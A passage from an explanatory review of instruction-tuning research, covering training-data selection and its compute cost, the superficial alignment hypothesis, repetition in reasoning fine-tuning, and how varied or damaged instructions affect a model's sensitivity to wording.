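Only RDS+ and GTR improved with the larger pool, although it should help any good selection method because it contains everything in the smaller one. The other methods probably didn't improve because 10,000 examples are the top 5 percent of the small pool but the top 0.2 percent of the large one. A score that loosely tracks usefulness can work when selecting a larger share of the pool but still put mostly odd examples at the very top, such as one-word answers or answers that don't match their questions.

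Unlike random choice, IFD and perplexity, RDS+ used between 8 and 500 labelled examples from each benchmark (none of them in the test questions). Its lead of almost ten points over random choice therefore partly comes from knowing what the test will be like. The lead also varied greatly between benchmarks. AlpacaEval, where RDS+ scored 53.5 and random choice 15.1, accounts for more than half of the lead, and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K for another quarter. On MMLU, the difference was 0.6 points.

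The selection method also matters, even when the target is known. LESS and the embedding models used the same examples as RDS+ but did worse, and the NV model barely beat random choice on the large pool.

Automatic selection has had mixed results when it doesn't use examples from the benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to choose one set of 326,000 training examples for all seven benchmarks. The trained model averaged 50.9 when the selection was based on benchmark examples and 47.8 when it was based on ordinary user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Balanced random selection averaged 47.5. Requests from Arena-Hard worked nearly as well as benchmark examples on this pool but badly on the Tülu 3 pool.

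IFD also did badly in this test, with an average of 35.7. It failed on benchmarks such as SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, where it scored 17.0 and randomly chosen training examples scored over 80. But on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended chat, IFD scored 57.4, above Tülu 2 and the standard version of RDS+. Testing only open-ended chat would have made IFD look like an excellent measure of quality.

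Averaging an example's similarity to all seven tasks lowered RDS+'s score from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities to GSM8K run higher than similarities to AlpacaEval, so averaging favors examples that resemble GSM8K over those that would help with chat. Selecting examples for each task in turn avoids this.

Ivison and colleagues then varied the number of examples selected from 10,000 to 2.5 million. RDS+ beat balanced random choice at every size. With Llama 3.1 and 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool, RDS+ averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice. That gain is modest, and the RDS+ score comes from only one run, while the random score is the mean of three runs.

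### Whether selection is worth its cost

A method that reads millions of examples to pick a few thousand can easily use more compute than it saves. Ivison and colleagues estimate the cost from the number of parameters $N$, the pool size $P$ and the number of selected examples $D$. They count $6N$ operations for each token in training and $2N$ for each token that the model only reads, and assume 2,048 tokens per example:

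$$C_{\text{random}}=2\cdot 2048\cdot 6ND$$

$$C_{\text{RDS+}}=2\cdot 2048\cdot 6ND+2\cdot 2048\cdot 2NP$$

By these formulas, picking 10,000 examples from 5.8 million takes about 194 times as much compute as training on them. The measured times give a similar ratio. Processing the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours of H100 processor time, and training on 10,000 examples takes half an hour. With the same compute, a developer could train on far more randomly chosen examples.

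With 326,000 selected examples, selection takes only about six times as much compute as training. Together they use as much compute as training on 2.3 million random examples, or 39 percent of the compute needed to train on the whole pool, and give almost the same average score. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ beats random selection at equal compute from about this size upwards. Developers can reduce the compute further by reusing the stored results or by selecting with a smaller model. Selecting with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average score of 61.9 across eight trained models, compared with 63.0 when selecting with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

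### When random choice is hard to beat

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, compared six selection methods with random choice on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. None of the six uses an outside grader, because grading so many examples with a commercial model would cost too much. The researchers picked 10,000 examples with each method and tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them. They also tried five random draws.

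This gives 24 averages, one for each combination of method, dataset and model. Five are above the best of the five random draws, ten are below the worst, and nine fall in between. A method no better than random selection would beat all five draws one time in six, or about four times in 24, so five successes are close to what chance would produce. Ten failures are more than chance would produce, and six of them come from IFD and LESS.

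Xia and colleagues also report significance tests, in which no method did significantly better than random choice. These tests add little evidence, because each compares scores that range from about 30 to over 80 across benchmarks, and that much variation would hide a gain of one or two points.

The poor result for LESS is consistent with the good one that Ivison and colleagues got with a small pool. Xia and colleagues wanted a general model, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from their pool as its target, which removed the information that makes the method useful. They did not test RDS+.

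They conclude that variety matters more than quality. To test this, they grouped similar examples in OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest scorers from every cluster rather than from the whole pool. This raised the average in six of eight cases, by up to five points, but all eight averages stayed below the mean of the random draws. The experiment therefore shows that forcing variety repairs some of the harm done by selecting by a poor score, but not that it improves on a random sample, which already keeps the variety of the pool.

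Training on the full dataset beat the best random draw of 10,000 examples in all four pairings of dataset and model, by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

When Xia and colleagues picked examples by length within each cluster, Llama3-8B averaged 56.2 after training on OpenHermes, compared with 54.0 for the best random draw. With WildChat, selection by length also beat every random draw for Llama3-8B. Qwen2-7B showed no clear gain with either dataset. The benchmarks have right answers or rules that a program can check, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain Llama3-8B's gain. But long examples contain more tokens, so a model trained on 10,000 of them gets more training than one trained on 10,000 short ones.

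### Is answer length quality or quantity?

Necula and colleagues removed that advantage by giving their groups of low-, middle- and high-scoring examples about the same number of tokens. They compared four measures: the length of the whole example, the response ratio (answer tokens divided by prompt tokens), the rarity of the words in the answer, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN data in 48 runs.

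The response ratio was the most reliable predictor of low perplexity on held-out examples. Similarity between prompt and answer also seemed to work well on Super-NaturalInstructions, but on FLAN the group with middling similarity did best. That group contained 49 percent of the examples with the highest response ratios. When Necula and colleagues removed those examples and sorted the rest again, the middle group lost its lead. Removing the examples with the highest similarity barely changed the results for the response ratio. This suggests that similarity was partly a proxy for the response ratio.

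The evidence is stronger for perplexity than for answer quality. Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 100 held-out examples in each comparison, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Each run used one random seed, and it used only a tenth of the training data, so the results apply only to early training.

Training sets with the same number of tokens can also differ in how much they offer to learn from, since the answers provide most of the training signal. In the FLAN group with the highest response ratios, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median answer has 24.5. In the other two groups combined, the medians are 113.5 and 3. Judging by these medians, answers make up about 36 percent of the text in the top group and 3 percent in the rest. The study's best "quality" measure may therefore work largely because it finds the examples with the most answer text, which is a kind of quantity.

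Quantity and quality are also hard to separate when a developer selects from a large pool. In both tests by Ivison and colleagues, RDS+ selected 10,000 training examples, but models trained on its selections scored four points higher when it chose from 5.8 million examples instead of 200,000. The developer has to collect millions of examples before a program can find the best 10,000. No single score can rank examples for every purpose, because the best ones depend on the task. A one-word label, for example, is useful training for a reading test but nearly useless for chat.

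## What fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model

How many examples a model needs depends on what tuning has to do. Teaching a model mathematics from scratch would take a vast amount of data, but getting it to use mathematics it already knows might take very little. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, tuning mostly gets a model to use what it already knows.

### The hypothesis and its corollary

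Zhou and colleagues hypothesize in the LIMA paper that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use in conversations with people. Alignment here means instruction tuning and any preference or reinforcement learning that follows. A base model can continue a question like a quiz sheet, a forum thread or a helpful expert, and on this view tuning makes it respond like the expert.

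Zhou and colleagues infer that if tuning is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough. The claim about style can be true without the claim about the number of examples, and vice versa, though people often treat them as one.

A few examples might teach a model something it didn't learn in pretraining, such as the name of a product launched last week. For that task, the corollary would hold but the hypothesis would not. A model might also have a skill from pretraining but need many thousands of examples before it uses it reliably. So the number of examples a model needs is only indirect evidence of where its abilities came from.

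*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) splits the hypothesis into three claims and states it more strongly than the original. In this version, knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining, and a small number of examples can "saturate" performance, meaning that more examples would bring no improvement. The original wording is "almost entirely" and "sufficiently", so evidence against the stronger version may not refute the original.

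### Where base and tuned models differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of tuning on individual tokens. They had a tuned model answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose next.

Over 1,000 test prompts, the tuned model's chosen token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. At those rates, a 200-token answer would contain about 45 tokens that the base model did not rank first, including about 16 that it ranked fourth or lower.

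Most of the low-ranked tokens were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or were part of refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues found similar results in three pairs of models. In two of these, the tuned model had received only instruction tuning, so the pattern doesn't depend on human feedback.

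This is good evidence that tuning changes few tokens, but it doesn't show that the changes are unimportant, since one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. The base model was also continuing text that the tuned model had written. Once somebody has set up a problem properly, the next step is much easier to predict, so the base model might agree with most of a solution that it would never have started.

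Lin and colleagues therefore tried to get good answers from base models without any tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts about a thousand tokens of text in front of each request: a general description of a helpful and honest assistant, and three example answers written in a chatbot's style. The examples restate the question, give a detailed list where appropriate, and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. The average scores were:

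| Base model | Bare template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models did slightly better with prompting than their official tuned versions. Prompting changes no parameters, so whatever was needed to write these answers was already in the model or in the prompt, and the prompt's three examples can't contain much knowledge about a thousand different requests.

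The style of the examples made a large difference. When the prompt contained examples in a plain style, Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18. About a third of the gap between that score and its URIAL score comes from safety. But the URIAL answers were also more than twice as long, and a judge biased toward long, friendly answers would give higher scores for the style the prompt specified.

The tests were mostly chat requests. Lin and colleagues found that base models with URIAL remained weak at programming and mathematics, and they say both may still require tuning. Their results support the hypothesis for conversation but don't settle whether it holds for harder skills.

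### How much the last layer can recover

To measure how much of tuning is superficial, one has to define the word. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as anything a model can gain by changing only its last step. (They are a different group from the one behind AlpaGasus.)

In that step, the model multiplies its hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers left all earlier layers of the base model alone and added a correction $\Delta W$ to this matrix. The adjusted model's probabilities are then

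$$P_b=\text{softmax}\left((W+\Delta W)\,h\right)$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. They trained $\Delta W$ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to those of the tuned model. Since the earlier layers stay the same, the adjusted model processes the text exactly as the base model does, and only its choice of words can change.

The table compares this with other ways of adapting Llama-2-7B. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and the TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative. The last column shows how harmful the responses to dangerous requests were rated, with lower scores being better.

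| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| Base tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| Base with new last step | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

The new last step made the base model as safe as the chat model. Taking the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models together, it recovered 58 percent of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78 percent of their gain in truthfulness. But the smaller model recovered 94 percent of the truthfulness gain, and the larger one 67 percent.

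The safety results also show that the hypothesis can hold where its corollary fails. Refusing dangerous requests is superficial by this definition, yet tuning the base model on LIMA's thousand examples made it more harmful. LIMA contains very few refusals, and a small set can't be relied on to teach even a superficial behavior that it barely covers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap in mathematics comes from reasoning and from combining information across the text. In their example, a customer spends \$204, \$160 and \$330 at a bakery. The base model added up the wrong numbers. With the new last step, it set out the calculation line by line and got all three amounts right, but gave the total as \$894. The chat model gave the correct total, \$694.

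In this example, writing out the steps is a matter of style, but it also got the model most of the way to the answer, so style and skill are hard to separate. The extra accuracy on GSM8K may come largely from a habit of working in steps, which lets the base model use arithmetic it already had. The final answer is wrong by a single digit, so counting changed tokens would make the error look trivial.

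### Reasoning keeps improving with more data

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the corollary on tasks with right answers. They tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, as far as the data for each task allowed. The tasks were mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require combining several facts. In every case, accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

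$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 4, for example, a doubling would raise accuracy from 40 to about 48 percent. The curve must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, but over the range tested it showed no sign of levelling off after a few hundred examples.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. After 100 examples, Llama 3 models made almost no formatting errors, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to a thousand examples and beyond. This fits the idea that models learn style quickly, but it contradicts the claim that style is all they learn from fine-tuning.

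A thousand examples could still achieve a lot if they were the right ones. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7 percent on GSM8K after training on LIMA and 46.5 percent after training on a thousand mathematics problems. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4 percent of the time and the math-trained model's less than 1 percent of the time. The judging prompt came from the LIMA paper and evidently led GPT-4o to favor chatty explanations over correct results. Preference tests of this kind are poor evidence that a model has learned everything it needs.

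Better scores with more data don't prove that tuning creates new abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues say their models either improved their reasoning or learned to apply it more effectively, and either change would raise benchmark scores. Every model also made three passes through its training set, so models with larger sets got more training as well as more examples.

New facts are a clearer test, since a base model can't have learned about events that hadn't happened yet. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They report that models tuned for multihop reasoning were better than the base model at learning such facts and using them in further questions. Tuning can therefore add knowledge, which refutes the version with "entirely" but not the original, because a hundred facts add very little to what a model learns in pretraining.

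### Style without knowledge

Most instruction data isn't designed to teach particular facts. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) asked whether models learn useful knowledge from it anyway. They compared ordinary tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has almost 17 million entries, their kind of correction would need only about 66,000 numbers.

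Fine-tuning with LoRA changed the base model's token choices very little, and mainly at the beginning of sentences. Increasing the LoRA training set from 1,000 examples to 326,000 made no significant difference to any of the five qualities that GPT-4 rated. Full fine-tuning changed token choices throughout the answer and usually made it less accurate. A Llama 2 model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000. On medical questions, it also beat a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

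Ghosh and colleagues traced many of the errors to the training data. A fully tuned model would answer a question with details taken from a training example on a similar subject. Models also learned to write long, detailed answers, and they made up details when they lacked the knowledge.

These results mostly support the hypothesis. The useful part of tuning was style, which the model learned from a small set of examples, and the facts came from pretraining. Full tuning fits the hypothesis less well because it clearly changed the content of answers too. The hypothesis therefore describes successful tuning better than it describes the full range of what tuning can do.

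Some of the harm may come from the training settings. All the models had the same learning rate, five times the initial rate Zhou and colleagues used for LIMA, and a rate that suits LoRA can be too high for full tuning. Tuning on a poorly matched format can also make a model look as if it has lost a skill. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which tuning LLaMA-13B on Super-NaturalInstructions cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard from 36.9 to 2.8. The training answers are mostly short, so the model may simply have stopped writing out its reasoning.

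Ghosh and colleagues also warn against extending their findings to fine-tuning in general. They used broad instruction sets and judged open-ended answers, while Raghavendra and colleagues trained on one task at a time and tested the same task. Both can be right, because a general instruction set may add little knowledge while thousands of mathematics problems make a model better at mathematics.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on answers from ChatGPT, including about 50,000 conversations users had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the tuned models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help, but starting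 from a larger base model did.

The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the best of them gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but nearly all of the content was wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss these errors. The study supports the hypothesis, since broad tuning changed the models' style but not their knowledge. It also suggests that raters' approval is weak evidence that a small set has produced a capable model.

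The results were different when Gudibande and colleagues trained only on short factual questions. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test based on Wikipedia, and LLaMA's accuracy on that test rose sharply towards ChatGPT's. The model probably learned to recall facts it already had and to state them in the form the test required, since 6,000 answers are unlikely to have contained most of the facts in the test.

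### Measuring adaptation in bits

Much of this disagreement comes from vague terms. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a measure of how much information someone has to add to a model for it to reach a given score.

They define the complexity of a task as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches the score. A program to solve school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. A program that can use a pretrained model might be very short. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity given the model is

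$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\left\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\right\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that, for many complex tasks, a short program can reach a high score by using a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute this minimum in general, because there is no way to rule out a shorter program that nobody has thought of. But any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

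- A program can store a prompt, such as a URIAL prompt, and put it in front of every question.
- A program can store some training examples, tune the model on them, and then answer the questions.
- A program can store the finished changes to the model's weights, such as a LoRA correction.

They count the length of the script and whatever it stores, but not standard software libraries. They compress the stored text with the model itself. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1, so text that the model predicts well takes up very few bits.

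The programs that worked were short and were mostly compressed prompts. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, the base model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2 percent on GSM8K. None of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6 percent without help. A program of similar length raised Olmo3-7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4. The paper describes this as adapting a model with "just a few kilobytes".

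The last few points required far more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as many, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. For the smaller SmolLM3, scores kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. The true minimum could be far lower, because a program could in principle store the training data, which takes only about 4 megabytes for this task, and repeat the training.

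This largely reconciles the earlier findings. Lin and colleagues found a short program that gets good results in conversation, and LIMA is a somewhat longer one. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that higher scores in mathematics take more data, and so perhaps a longer program, but a short program could still produce most of the improvement.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that reasoning needs deep changes. When they retrained only the last layer of Olmo3-7B, as Chen and colleagues had, the programs were long and scored badly, while other programs were shorter and did better. Failing to recover a skill by retraining the last layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacked it, because the skill may be present in a form that changing this layer can't recover.

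The restatement gives no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so it is hard to say what result would refute it. The researchers have no estimate of a task's complexity without a model and have to assume it is large. They also measure only the finished program, not the work of finding it, even though a half-kilobyte prompt may be the best of many that a developer tried.

A short program also doesn't prove that pretraining supplied the skill, because developers can express some useful rules very briefly. Comparisons of models before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, have the same problem. After post-training, SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B needed a program of only about a kilobyte to perform close to their best. The researchers take this as a sign that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, but the program would be just as short if post-training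 had taught the abilities outright, since they would also be in the weights. Post-training had included the training data for both of the main tests, and it raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, higher than any program achieved with the pretrained model.

### Worked solutions to hard problems

Since 2025, the debate over whether to use a thousand examples or a million has returned in the training of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. Ye, Huang and colleagues' dataset, LIMO ("Less Is More for Reasoning"), has fewer than 1,000 worked solutions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained their model s1 on about 1,000. The OpenThoughts project assembled more than a million.

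These projects are hard to compare because they differ in the amount of training as well as the number of solutions. The LIMO model trained for 15 passes through its data and the s1 model for five, so LIMO processed at most 15,000 solutions, counting repeats, and s1 about 5,000. A single pass through OpenThoughts covers more than a million.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated the two in a controlled experiment. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and spent them either on many examples seen once or on fewer examples seen many times. The tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average accuracy of three base models after training was, in percent:

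| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well with 400 examples repeated 128 times as with 51,200 examples seen once. The smaller Qwen model did best at eight passes and got much worse with more. Repetition beat new examples even though the researchers chose each model's learning rate by testing the single-pass set-up, which should have favoured new examples.

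Scores stopped improving at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. By then its loss on held-out solutions had risen considerably. LIMA similarly got worse at predicting held-out text while its answers improved. Kopiczko and colleagues cannot explain why memorising helps.

Part of the gain came from learning to end a solution within the limit of 30,000 tokens. Models trained for one pass through their data finished only 24 percent of their solutions, while those trained for 32 passes finished about 89 percent. An unfinished solution has no answer and scores zero. Although ending a solution is a superficial matter of format, one pass through 51,200 examples did not teach it reliably. Learning it took a lot of training, but not many different examples.

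Olmo3-7B learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones. After 16 passes, it scored 40.0 percent on the 2024 AIME when trained on wrong solutions and 37.3 percent when trained on correct ones. The difference is too small to mean much on a test of 30 problems, and wrong solutions may come from harder problems, which could make them more useful. Still, a model that learns from wrong answers may be learning to work through a problem at length with skills it already has, and is probably not learning new mathematical facts from them.

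New examples can still help when they are good and the model gets enough training to learn from them. When Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of passes at 16 and increased the examples from 400 to 1,600, Olmo3-7B's average rose from 26.1 to 35.5 percent with solutions from a strong model, Qwen3-8B. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, it barely moved, from 20.6 to 20.8 percent. The experiment stopped at 51,200 updates, so it doesn't show whether a thousand solutions or a million would work better with far more training.

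## Whether more varied training data makes a model less sensitive to wording

Training on more wordings of each task makes small models less sensitive to wording, though mostly for wordings they have already seen. There is less evidence on whether a wider variety of tasks helps, and training on misspelled or otherwise damaged instructions helps only a little. Tuning on a single instruction can also make a model much less sensitive to wording on the task that instruction describes.

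### More wordings for each task

Sanh and colleagues argued for using many diverse prompts, based on a test of T0 in which they varied the number of prompts per dataset. They measured the median score on held-out tasks and the spread of scores across test prompts. Sun and colleagues' results for T0++ showed that rewording still affects models trained on varied prompts.

PAFT (2025), short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, replaces hand-written templates with paraphrases from a commercial language model. It trains on one paraphrase for a fixed number of steps, then moves to the next, so that the model does not come to depend on any of them. Sadrieh cites both T0 and PAFT as evidence that training on several wordings beats training on one, but notes that PAFT's developers did not test other schedules. (In his own tests, simply shuffling the wordings usually worked at least as well.)

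When Wei and colleagues tested extra templates for FLAN, they measured only average accuracy. Sadrieh also measured how steady results were across wordings, using two small base models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. He trained them on 48 datasets with one, two or three templates per dataset, all the templates that share the same expected answers (5.3 on average), or every usable template (6.3 on average). He then tested them on 11 datasets of held-out tasks, each with its own templates. In the table, scores are ROUGE-L times 100, and "worst" is the score with the worst template for each dataset. The variance is the conditional local variance, and lower is steadier.

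| Templates per dataset | Llama average | Llama worst | Llama variance | Qwen average | Qwen worst | Qwen variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 27.4 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 37.9 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 32.6 | 0.127 | 53.2 | 37.9 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 26.9 | 0.120 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 0.125 |
| 5.3 | 52.2 | 30.9 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 44.1 | 0.124 |
| 6.3 | 54.1 | 37.5 | 0.114 | 54.9 | 45.2 | 0.119 |

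Training on more templates mainly helped the models with the templates they handled worst. Between the first row and the last, the worst-template score rose by 10 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen, while the best-template score barely changed for either. The rise was uneven, and Llama did worse with three training templates than with two, probably because the third was a poor one.

The first row uses the first template of each dataset, which overstates how much steadier Llama became. A Llama model trained on the third template alone had a variance of 0.103, lower than any in the table, though its average score was only 47.2. Training on every template lowered the variance by 11 percent for Llama and 12 percent for Qwen, compared with the mean of three single-template models.

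The improvement was much bigger on new examples from the training datasets. There, training on all the templates instead of one cut the variance from 0.066 to 0.029 for Llama and from 0.070 to 0.033 for Qwen. But this test used templates that the multi-template models had trained on, while each single-template model had seen only one per dataset. Sadrieh concludes that the advantage of many templates comes largely from covering more of the wordings in the test. The models seem to have learned particular wordings more than a general ability to ignore wording.

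Some of the gain may also come from extra training. Every model made one pass through its data, so a model with six templates per dataset received about six times as many updates as a model with one template. Sadrieh reports that longer training did not help in early tests. Still, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating examples greatly helped reasoning models, so giving every model the same number of updates would have made this a better test.

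The benefit is less certain for larger models. Sadrieh also trained two 8-billion-parameter models on either one template or an average of 5.3 templates that share the same answers. With more templates, the variance was about 14 percent lower for Llama3.1-8B but no lower for Qwen3-8B. He advises caution about the Qwen result because the training left out that model's output layer.

### Picking one good template

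If a developer could identify the best template for each dataset, more might be unnecessary. Sadrieh tested this by ranking the templates with a model trained on many of them, and then training new models on only the best or only the worst of each dataset. The average scores on held-out tasks were:

| Single template per dataset | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | 48.1 | 52.1 |
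| Chosen at random | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Ranked best | 44.9 | 53.2 |
| Ranked worst | 42.1 | 54.1 |

Qwen performed better and more consistently when trained on the "worst" templates than on the "best" ones. Llama did worse with either selection than with randomly chosen templates. The same template ranked best for both models on only about 30 percent of the datasets, so a developer could not simply reuse one model's ranking for another. Evidently, a template that gets good answers from a trained model is not always a good one to train on. However, Sadrieh tried only automatic rankings, and a person might choose better templates.

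### More kinds of task

The clearest test of removing tasks comes from an embedding model, which produces numbers rather than answers. In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a model called INSTRUCTOR that reads an instruction along with each text, so the same question can get different numbers depending on whether the user wants to find supporting documents or detect duplicate questions. Training makes the numbers more similar for texts that belong together than for texts that don't.

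Su and colleagues trained on 330 datasets, 300 of which came from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote five paraphrased instructions for every test dataset and measured the performance gap between the best and worst ones. The gap grew substantially when they left those 300 datasets out of training.

They attribute the difference to the variety of the task definitions. But removing 300 of the 330 datasets took away tasks and examples as well as wordings. The instructions for the remaining 30 follow one pattern, as in "Represent the Wikipedia question for retrieving supporting documents", so the model trained only on those saw little variety in phrasing. It may have become more sensitive because it saw fewer tasks, fewer styles of instruction, or both.

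The result also may not carry over to chat models. A paraphrase can shift an embedding slightly without changing which texts are closest to it, and embeddings are not scored on answer format. A chat model generates its answer one token at a time, so a small shift early in the answer can change everything after it.

### Damaged instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tried a cruder kind of variety. They damaged training instructions in six ways:

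- removing common words such as "the";
- shuffling a quarter of the words;
- deleting a quarter of the words;
- replacing a quarter of the words with another model's guesses;
- inserting extra words;
- adding spelling mistakes.

They changed only the instructions, not the inputs or answers. A damaged instruction might read "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier , the to understand form." Training on such noise could stop a model from depending on exact phrasing, much as training on blurred pictures can make an image classifier more robust.

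They tuned four base models on about 123,000 examples with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions damaged. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models when every test instruction was damaged as well:

| Model | Test | Not tuned | Tuned on clean instructions | Half damaged | All damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
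| | BBH | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | MMLU | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| | BBH | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| | BBH | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

Most of the gains from training on damaged instructions instead of clean ones are under a point. The largest is on BBH with Qwen-2.5-7B, but the untuned model did just as well there, so training on damaged instructions only avoided a loss that training on clean ones caused.

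Some of Alajrami and colleagues' results on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K look faulty. Qwen-2.5-7B scored only about 13 percent when a quarter of the test instructions were damaged, but about 45 percent when all of them were. It scored about 80 percent on undamaged questions, so with three quarters of the test undamaged it should have scored at least 60 percent. The scores rise almost in proportion to the share of damaged questions, as if the evaluation had marked the undamaged ones wrong.

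In a separate experiment, they tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions whose words were in random order. When tested with normal instructions, it scored 62.3 on BBH, compared with 60.9 after normal training. The difference is about the size of the variation between runs, but the scrambling did no harm. They suggest that the model could often infer the task from the input. The test prompts also contained solved examples, which make the instruction matter much less, as Gu and colleagues found.

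None of this measures sensitivity to a proper paraphrase, because damaging an instruction may change the task. In one test question, a replacement turned "correct adjective order" into "following adjective order", and the Llama-3.1-70B model trained only on damaged instructions chose the wrong answer. A person could not reliably have answered that question from the damaged instruction either.

### Training on a single instruction

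Developers who adapt a model to one job often use the same instruction for every training example. This should make the model most sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested this on a search task in which a model reads a query and a passage and labels the passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant".

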